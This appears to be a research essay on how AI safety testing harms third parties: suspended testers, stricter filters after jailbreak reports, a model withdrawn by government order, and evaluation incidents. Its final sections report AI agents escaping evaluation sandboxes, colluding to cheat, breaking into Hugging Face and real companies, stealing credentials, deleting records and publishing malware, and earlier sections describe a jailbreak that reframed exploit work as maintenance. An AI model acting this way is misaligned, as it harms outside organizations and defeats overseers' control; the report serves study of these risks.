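The first systematic discussion of suspended testers was *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024). It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but it described an artist whose tests showed that Midjourney's system could reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist without warning or justification. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it difficult to open new accounts. A ban on a card could also affect someone else who pays with it, such as another member of a research group, but the paper reports no such case.

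Tim Boucher, a trust and safety researcher, found that an image generator would produce nude images from prompts containing innocent-sounding words such as "beach party". The company, which he does not name, had no private channel for reporting the problem, so he published it. Boucher says in *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, a statement to the US Copyright Office, that the company suspended him without explanation or appeal after a journalist reproduced the flaw and wrote about it. A second journalist then found that the flaw was still there. Boucher stopped testing because he feared legal liability if he opened another account. His suspension also mattered to people who had never used the service, because anyone could have misused the flaw to make fake nude images of them and Boucher was no longer checking whether the company had fixed it.

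In the best-known recent case, a security researcher who posts as log4j used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to study the software of a Samsung television. *Reverse Engineer Anything* (Koebler, 2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the researcher's account for "cyber abuse". *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), dates the ban to October 23, 2026, and reports that the researcher also lost about $500 in credit. On November 3, OpenAI restored the account and apologized for wrongly deactivating it.

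Koebler also quotes an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, who called such blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" and said Codex users were free to reverse engineer things. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) describes a developer who reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning on November 2 after asking Codex to review their own code. These people were testing a television and a program, and the AI model was only their tool, but the cases still show that OpenAI's monitoring had trouble telling security research from an attack.

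*OpenAI account Terminated after using trulens library!*, a post on the forum of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes a case closer to an automated evaluation. A student says they ran an evaluation exercise from an online course and lost their OpenAI account the following night. In its notice, OpenAI blamed "you or a member of your organization". The student suspected the evaluation software, but the only evidence is the timing.

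All of these people were doing the testing or research themselves, and the companies acted against their own accounts. The clearest case of harm to colleagues happened at Belo, a financial technology company. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts there at once, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that it took 15 hours to restore them. The only explanation given was that the suspension had been a false positive. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the suspension as a malfunction of Anthropic's automated enforcement system.

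The same month, an employee of an agricultural technology company described something similar in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, posted under the name alpinisme. The employee says that about 70 people woke up to suspension notices and that no one, including the account's administrators, had been warned. Each email read as if it concerned only the recipient, so the employee first wondered what they had done wrong. The company's separate API account kept working, and the company even received a renewal bill for it, but the administrators could no longer log in to see its usage. The employee wondered whether conversations about fertilizer had triggered the suspension. Anthropic had still not replied a day and a half later. These details come from a single anonymous post.

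Nothing links either case to a safety test, but both show that a provider can suspend a whole company without warning, and in Belo's case by mistake. A red-team run looks far more like abuse than ordinary office work does, so a test has very likely cut off a tester's colleagues at some point, though this is an inference. Evidence would be hard to collect because providers often don't tell customers what triggered a suspension, and a website's visitors see only that the assistant has stopped working.

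Anthropic's published totals don't show how many bans involved tests, or how many people lost access because of someone else's behavior. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, along with 398,000 appeals, 42,000 of them successful. In the previous six months, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and granted 1,700 of 52,000 appeals. The success rate rose from about 3% to 11%, which may mean more mistakes, better reviews or a different mix of cases. Most banned users never appeal, and many of the accounts may have been throwaways.

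### Reviewers, and the case for acting fast

Tests may also take up reviewers' time. The 40,000-request jailbreak evaluation described earlier would produce 8,000 flags if the classifier caught a fifth of the requests. At 30 seconds each, reading all the flagged requests would take about 67 hours. But a reviewer who sees them grouped by account can probably recognize a test after reading twenty. The burden is therefore likely to be small unless the tester uses many accounts, each of which may become a separate investigation. Other customers would notice only a longer wait for their appeals.

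Distorted detection seems the more serious possibility, although there is no direct evidence of it. Suppose real attacks make up one request in 10,000. Then 10 million requests would include 1,000 attacks, and a single 40,000-request test would outnumber them forty to one. A provider that tuned its monitoring on this traffic without labeling the test would mostly learn to recognize that tester's prompts. It might also conclude that misuse had surged. These mistakes are much easier to avoid when testers announce themselves. Ignoring everything that resembles a test would be a bad solution, because attackers could then avoid detection by copying prompts from public test collections.

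Providers nevertheless have good reasons to act before they are certain. Accounts in the copying campaigns averaged 670 exchanges each, which an account could finish within minutes, before a person had read any of them. A warning would also prompt the attacker to move to the next account. Delay is riskier when a model has dangerous skills, and OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" on its own scale of cybersecurity risk, above the "High" rating of GPT-5.6 Cyber. Anthropic would also need more than 600 people working full time to check its bans by hand, assuming five minutes for each of about 63,000 bans a day (11.4 million in total).

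This argument is strongest for new accounts with no history. It is much weaker for an established company with 60 employees, which has a name and a billing address and can't quickly disappear. In that case, the provider could immediately block the suspicious requests or the suspicious user, then have a person review the case before cutting off everyone else. OpenAI already does something similar on a small scale when it delays its answer to a suspicious user until an extra check is complete.

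## Do safety filters become stricter for everyone after a tester finds a weakness?

Sometimes they do. In the clearest case, Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past the model's safeguards. The classifier blocked their technique, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests from other users more often. Anthropic has since cut the number of blocked requests considerably. Other filters have also become stricter, but people outside the provider often can't tell whether a test was the reason.

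### From a report to a new filter

A provider that receives a report of a jailbreak first has to reproduce it. Its staff send the reported prompts to the model several times, because answers vary, and check whether the results are dangerous. Not every jailbreak is worth fixing, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each one on how far it goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily other people could find it. A jailbreak that takes an expert all day and yields only what a weaker model would produce without one would score low.

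If the provider decides to block the technique, it needs examples beyond the reported prompt, since an attacker could reword that prompt. One good report can be enough to generate them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that started with as few as one successful jailbreak per strategy and used a language model to write many similar ones. A classifier trained on the enlarged collection cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of unfamiliar variants by a factor of more than 15.

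Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale before it released Fable 5. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company collected harmful exchanges about hacking, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and kept adding attacks generated by its automated red-teaming systems. A good training set also needs harmless requests that look like the attacks, because without them the classifier may learn to block anything that mentions passwords.

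The filter has two stages. A small program called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If the probe finds something suspicious, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the filter uses both results to determine whether to block it.

After a tester finds a jailbreak, the provider can retrain a classifier or lower its threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a request. Lowering the threshold takes minutes, but it affects every request with a similar score, including many unrelated to the jailbreak. Retraining takes longer and can be more precise. The provider usually deploys either change to all ordinary customers of the model, because it can't know who will try the jailbreak next.

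### Missed attacks and false positives

A program's owner and a thief may ask about its security holes in exactly the same words, so lowering a filter's threshold to block more thieves also blocks more owners. Only a classifier that better separates the two groups can block more thieves and fewer owners at once.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. The margin is partly meant to limit the harm from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks work only for a narrow kind of request, so an attacker who gets past the classifier may reach only requests within the margin, where the answers are very unlikely to do harm. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected the extra blocks to frustrate users.

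Small changes in error rates affect many people on a large service. In this invented example, a model receives 100 million harmless requests and 10,000 harmful ones a month. A patch raises the filter's false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3% and reduces the share of harmful requests it misses from 5% to 1%. The filter now blocks 300,000 harmless requests a month instead of 100,000, and it stops 400 more harmful ones. That is 500 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful request stopped, which is worthwhile if the harmful requests could help someone shut down a hospital, but not if they would only produce something that anyone can find with a search engine.

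The additional blocks may also affect some users much more than the average suggests. If all 200,000 fall on programmers, who send a tenth of the harmless requests, their false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. For a coding agent that sends 200 requests in an afternoon, the chance of at least one false positive rises from 18% to 99%, assuming the mistakes are independent. The rate doesn't change for a customer who uses the same model to write wedding speeches.

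Research on classifiers suggests that strong protection need not cause this many false positives. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of red teaming but refused far too many harmless requests. An updated version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic. A successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic presented in January 2026, had a refusal rate of 0.05%. Anthropic modeled Fable 5's hacking filter on this work, but the earlier classifiers mainly guarded against chemical, biological and similar weapons. Hacking is probably harder to filter, because ordinary programmers look for software flaws every day.

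### The July 2026 classifier

Fable 5's filters were already strict when the model came out on June 9. Anthropic said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. CodingFleet (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, measured a fallback rate of about 8–9% across its benchmarks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since benchmarks probably contain more difficult technical questions than ordinary sessions.

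The Amazon report led to the suspension of Fable 5 for all users, and the model returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch the behavior in the report, and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. The link between the test and the stricter filter is unusually clear here because Anthropic itself identified both the report it was responding to and the effect on other users.

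Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives some idea of whether safety filters become stricter for everyone. The company ran its benchmarks on the model in June and again after it returned.

| Mercor's test | June | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Software: integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: observability | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services work by agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

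The overall software score fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%, still well above Opus 4.8's 45.3%. Almost all of the loss came from observability tasks, which involve finding a fault from the records that a running system produces. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier. The pattern of losses fits that explanation, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes to the service.

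Some developers were affected much more. In rentierdigital's *I Paid Premium Price for the Best AI Model on the Market*, a blogger logged 42 requests over four days and found that another model had answered 29 of them (69%). That rate doesn't represent typical use, because the blogger had chosen a security audit, login code and debugging, which were especially likely to trigger the filter. Writing and planning sessions never triggered it.

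The same post repeats results from BridgeBench, another coding benchmark, where the debugging score reportedly fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Nine of the twelve tasks reportedly went to Opus 4.8 and were counted as zero. These second-hand figures don't quite fit together, because with nine zeros in twelve tasks, a simple average could be at most 25 out of 100. Counting every fallback as a failure also exaggerates the loss to users, who still get an answer from a capable model.

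In September, Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, which allowed a cleaner comparison. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that the hacking safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, even though the affected tasks had nothing to do with hacking. The gap of 5.1 percentage points reflects all of the hacking safeguards together, so the share due to Amazon's report is unknown.

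One false positive can also affect the rest of a conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. After that, it may fall back again because the flagged request is still part of the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't type can trigger one.

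### Whom did the July patch protect?

Users who run into a stricter filter may also benefit from it. The programmers who lost time in July build websites and store customers' data, and a model that helps criminals find security holes puts both at risk. Strict filters can also let a company release a model sooner. Anthropic says the alternative to Fable 5's biology filter was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. It also says its tests of the hacking safeguards were essential to deciding that Fable 5 was safe enough for the public.

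The July patch probably added little direct protection, though. Anthropic says that the reported technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and that all eight other models it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. A criminal stopped by the new classifier could have used one of those models instead. Anthropic had an interest in playing down a flaw in its own product, but it also reports that a US government testing center examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

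The patch is easier to justify as a precaution. Someone who can reach the safety margin today may later build on the same technique, and a provider would rather close the gap before that happens. The patch may also have helped restore the model for everyone. But both benefits are hard to measure, and a developer whose debugging session kept switching to a weaker model had good reason to doubt that the patch was worth the disruption.

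### How long the stricter filters lasted

The stricter filtering introduced in July seems to have lasted about two months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at its launch, before the July classifier existed. Fable 5.1 also lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, so Anthropic was now allowing something very close to what it had hurried to block.

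The improvement may be smaller than it sounds. In that document, Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not supposed to block the request. The company also widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model was better at hacking. The classifier still blocks harmless requests within that margin, but Anthropic doesn't count those blocks as false positives.

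Figures for the next version avoid this problem because they cover all blocks. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Blocks for hacking fell by about 60% and those for biology by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, its classifiers have become more accurate, not just more lenient. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research and penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses. Organizations can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser filters, for such work.

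Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, because it feared that the model could help someone develop a weapon and because harmless and dangerous research can look alike. No test report had prompted this strictness. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then loosened the filter. Its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules for what to allow and what to block, and asked experts for comments. They produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

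These are much the same steps as in patching a jailbreak, but there was less urgency. Anthropic had the stricter hacking filter running 19 days after it suspended the model. People with questions about their lab results waited from June 9 until early August.

In other cases, filters become stricter for unknown reasons. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that Google's Gemini app began refusing harmless requests, including creative writing and a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, after an update in late August. A user also posted a red-team report on the same filters to Google's developer forum, but there is no good evidence that testing contributed to the change. The article, which is on an anonymous site, dates the report to August 9 in one place and to September 9, after the update, in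 another. Google's release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models".

### A filter that users could not see

Fable 5 originally had one hidden safeguard, meant to stop people from using the model to speed up the development of other powerful AI systems. If someone asked for help with the infrastructure that trains such systems, for example, the model gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 30,000 answers a month on a service with 100 million monthly requests.

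No tester's discovery led to this safeguard, but secrecy does help against people who probe a filter. If they can see that a prompt has been blocked, they can reword it until it gets through, whereas an invisible filter makes it hard to tell whether they have succeeded.

A student whose harmless question triggered a hidden filter could have spent days following bad advice. Safety researchers could have tested a weakened model and published the results as its true ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the visible filters also caused trouble for evaluators, some of whom received refusals or answers from Opus 4.8.

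Researchers and developers objected within hours of the launch, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhanded way. By the next day Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible and apologized, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests of this kind now go openly to an Opus model. The company warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. But a visible false positive is usually less harmful than a hidden one, because the user knows to look for help elsewhere.

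### Stored conversations and paid refusals

Jailbreaks also affected customers' privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep all traffic for 30 days, even when they reached the model through another company's cloud. Anthropic said the data would help it detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and find and reduce false positives. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

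According to Anthropic's help pages, the rule changed things only for organizations that had arranged for the company to keep none of their data, so most customers noticed no difference. A law firm with such an arrangement had to accept 30 days of storage or do without the model. It faced this choice because of jailbreaks in general, and would have faced it even if no outside researcher had ever tested Fable 5.

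Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers pushed back, and in September Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that the data stays in cloud storage the customer controls, and it expected the system to reach enterprise customers later in 2026. Anthropic says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that this protects privacy just as well as keeping no data would, while still letting the company act against misuse.

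Anthropic also charges users of Fable 5 and 5.1 for some false positives, which are requests its filters block by mistake. It says it bills for certain refused requests "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". At $10 per million input tokens, an attacker who sends 100,000 prompts of 500 tokens each would pay $500 even if every one failed. A biology teacher whose 50,000-token textbook chapter triggers the filter would pay 50 cents. The charge applies to biology, distillation and the development of frontier AI models, where Anthropic says false positives are rarest. Programmers whose requests trigger the hacking filter pay nothing if it blocks them before the answer starts.

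## How did one test report lead to a model being withdrawn from all customers?

Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 reached senior US officials before Anthropic had fixed the weakness. The officials responded with an order against foreign users. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut the model off for everyone. The outage lasted about two and a half weeks. The weakness was probably minor, and most of the harm to customers came from the government's response.

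### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend software against attack. It released Fable 5 to the public with strict filters on hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested those filters within days. Fable 5 refused to review code for security holes, but it did much of the same work when the researchers described the task as ordinary maintenance. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a hole.

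*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

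Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. If the official is right, Anthropic had already turned down a chance to pause the model voluntarily.

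The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules treat giving them access as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and breaking the order could bring criminal penalties, so it suspended both models for all users. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Willison (2026) published the log of a script that repeatedly sent Fable 5 a short greeting and, at 9:59 p.m., got an error instead of a reply.

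Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the stricter classifier described earlier.

### What customers lost

Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model had been out for little more than three days, so the figure is probably the number of people who had access to it, including those who never used it. The company did not say how many active users it had.

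Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most people had a decent substitute. Willison then used Claude Opus 4.8 to work on a database problem. But Opus 4.8 had scored about 20 points lower than Fable 5 in Mercor's software tests that June.

Companies whose software called Fable 5 by name had a more urgent problem. The error message recommended Opus 4.8, but Willison's request failed instead of switching to that model automatically. If the travel agency had moved its chat assistant to Fable 5 that week, the assistant could have stopped answering on a Friday night and stayed down until someone changed the model name in the settings. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies could face interruptions even if their US staff would not have raised an access problem themselves. It also advised them to check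 regulations and promises to their customers before switching models, and those checks could take much longer than changing a setting.

Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software holes, so the Glasswing partners had no equal substitute. Some US partners waited two weeks, and others, including partners abroad, were still waiting when Fable 5 returned. Within days of the shutdown, William Wright, who runs the security company Closed Door Security, predicted huge logistical problems for critical industries (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*).

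Anthropic apologized to its customers but didn't mention refunds in its announcements of the suspension and the return. When Fable 5 came back, subscribers to most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it through July 7. After that, they had to buy usage credits.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

The order gave no details, so most of what is known about the government's reasoning comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters. That reasoning is stronger than Anthropic's supporters tended to admit. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and Anthropic itself had said that such a model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. Amazon's researchers got past those safeguards within days, and officials had no quick way to know how much further the method could go. Waiting could have let someone attack a bank, which would have been worse than customers needlessly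 losing a model they had only had since Tuesday. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

But the order was poorly suited to fixing a jailbreak. As written, it would have let every American keep using Fable 5 with the bypass still working, while a hospital's security team in France lost access. It makes more sense as an attempt to keep other countries from using a powerful model. Fortune (2026) lists concerns about unauthorized Chinese access among the reported reasons for the order. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because of a dispute over which foreign organizations had access to Mythos.

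Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Other models had reproduced the report's demonstration of an attack, and several weaker models could also identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic added that testers, including some from the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior.

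These are good reasons to think the reported results were harmless, but they are weaker evidence about the technique itself. The researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, which other models could also find. An attacker would care more about whether the technique could make Fable 5 find a flaw that no other model can. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but reproducing the report's examples with other models can't fully prove that.

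Anthropic also warned that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would halt across the industry. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, gives this some support. In July, FAR.AI's testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not those of Fable 5, which had its new classifier by then. However, an administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos.

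Amazon said little in public. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that the company doesn't share the details. The best defense of its conduct is that it told Anthropic first and then answered officials honestly. People familiar with Amazon say Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the model banned. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests at the White House's request.

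Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had made the kind of request defenders make every day, then done several steps of manual work. She did not consider this a bypass, and she argued that any attempt to block it would make the model worse at repairing software. She was only partly right about the fix. The new classifier stopped the technique, but it also interfered with ordinary programming, much as she had predicted.

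On June 14, a group of 54 security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. They argued that other models could already do this work and that the ban took good tools away from defenders while attackers kept improving. The letter soon had more than 100 signatures. But Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon report, so the letter adds little to what she and Anthropic had said about the bypass, though it is good evidence of how much defenders valued these models.

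### What caused the outage?

Without the test there would have been no report and probably no order that Friday. But the request was so ordinary that someone else would very likely have found the same gap, perhaps without telling Anthropic. Because the National Security Agency already wanted controls, some restriction might have come anyway. Blaming the test would also mean blaming nearly all useful red teaming, which exists to find such gaps.

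Amazon's disclosure is harder to judge. In traditional software security, a researcher tells the company privately and gives it a few months to fix the flaw before publishing. Amazon told Anthropic first and didn't publish. Telling the government as well isn't a breach of good practice. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says confidentiality agreements should allow it. The problem was that the treasury secretary learned of the finding in a phone call from a chief executive. If the report had gone first to the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which later examined the safeguards, officials could have had a technical opinion before they decided.

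The government's choice of remedy and deadline did the most damage. If it had given Anthropic two or three weeks to train the new classifier, and threatened an order only if the company failed, customers would have had the same patch on about the same date with no outage. The bypass would have stayed open in the meantime. That risk looks small in hindsight, but officials could not be sure of that on the first day. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order rested on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet.

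Anthropic shares some of the responsibility if it did refuse to pause the model that morning. The Decoder also reports that the order followed such a refusal. A voluntary pause would still have interrupted everyone's work, but it might have ended within days because the two sides would not have had to negotiate lifting a legal order.

Americans lost access too because there were no nationality checks, while the order barred everyone else directly. Checks would also have been difficult to apply to a model that other companies build into their products. Greenberg Traurig warned that the rules could cover indirect access through such products. The travel agency might have had to ask visitors for proof of citizenship before answering a question about suitcase weight limits. A small business would have found it far easier to switch to another model.

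### Would a severity scale have helped?

Officials and Anthropic had no shared way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. On June 18, Politico reported that they were working on one as part of a deal to restore access. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had developed with Glasswing partners. The scale runs from 0 for informational findings to 4 for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to find its level. The table applies the criteria to the Amazon report.

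| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond their existing tools | Zero if weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on more kinds of targets and tasks | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes less effort and skill with AI | Mixed: a simple request, then manual work |
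| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | High, since programmers make such requests anyway |

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and it gets level 0, however broad or easy to find it is. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak in the Amazon report is level 0. If the technique also worked for flaws that only Fable 5 can find, the other three criteria would count, and the level could be considerably higher.

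The score also depends on when someone grades the jailbreak. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Under the draft, graders may raise a jailbreak's level, for instance if it exploits a basic ability that would take a long time to patch, but they may not lower it. Moussouris said that the behavior in the Amazon report could not meaningfully be fixed. She meant this as a reason to leave the model alone, but it could also justify a higher level. It is unclear whether graders could raise a jailbreak from level 0 for this reason.

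The scale alone would probably not have prevented the outage. Anthropic made the capability-gain argument to officials that Friday, telling them that other models could do the same thing, and it didn't persuade them. They would have had little more reason to trust a score of zero from Anthropic itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but note that companies have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. They propose an independent organization to receive reports, grade them and set deadlines for companies to fix the problem. With such a body in place, Jassy could have told Bessent that an assessment was under way, and Bessent could have asked someone other than Anthropic about it. An agreement on what a government may do at each level would also have helped, but the draft only covers how serious a jailbreak is and doesn't address when officials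 may withdraw a model.

The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. In November 2026, five months after the shutdown, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a similar rating system. It grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

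## What happens when an automated test reaches outside systems?

People with no connection to the test may have to investigate a break-in and repair the damage. In 2026, AI agents under test entered the systems of Hugging Face and several other organizations, published malicious software and tried to trick volunteer programmers. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find out how well the models could hack. Other incidents that year probably happened while companies were training models, so they don't count as harms from safety testing.

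### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, which helps it decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. But some agents found previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and they reached the internet. They then looked for the answers to their tasks, guessing that Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, might have them.

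In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The report doesn't give the total number of test runs. Greenblatt (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research who helped investigate the incident, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

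After the attack, Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and ask its users to change their access tokens. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also says that the company reported the attack to law enforcement and found no sign of tampering with its public models. The disclosure doesn't say how much this work cost.

For its investigation, Hugging Face tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines.

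The agents also took over a program that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used someone's account at another service to store files. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data or service.

### Four AI companies and one contractor

Irregular is a security company that tests models for AI developers before release. Its tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. In several of these exercises, the models had access to the real internet although they had been told they didn't.

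OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The company found three incidents across six runs.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim, a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

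In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware. But running the package exposed one company's credentials, and Claude used them to enter the company's live database.

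In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped after it recognized that the company was real.

Those figures are out of date. In August, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed, including one of a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The total is now four incidents in seven runs. A much broader search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, found nothing else as severe.

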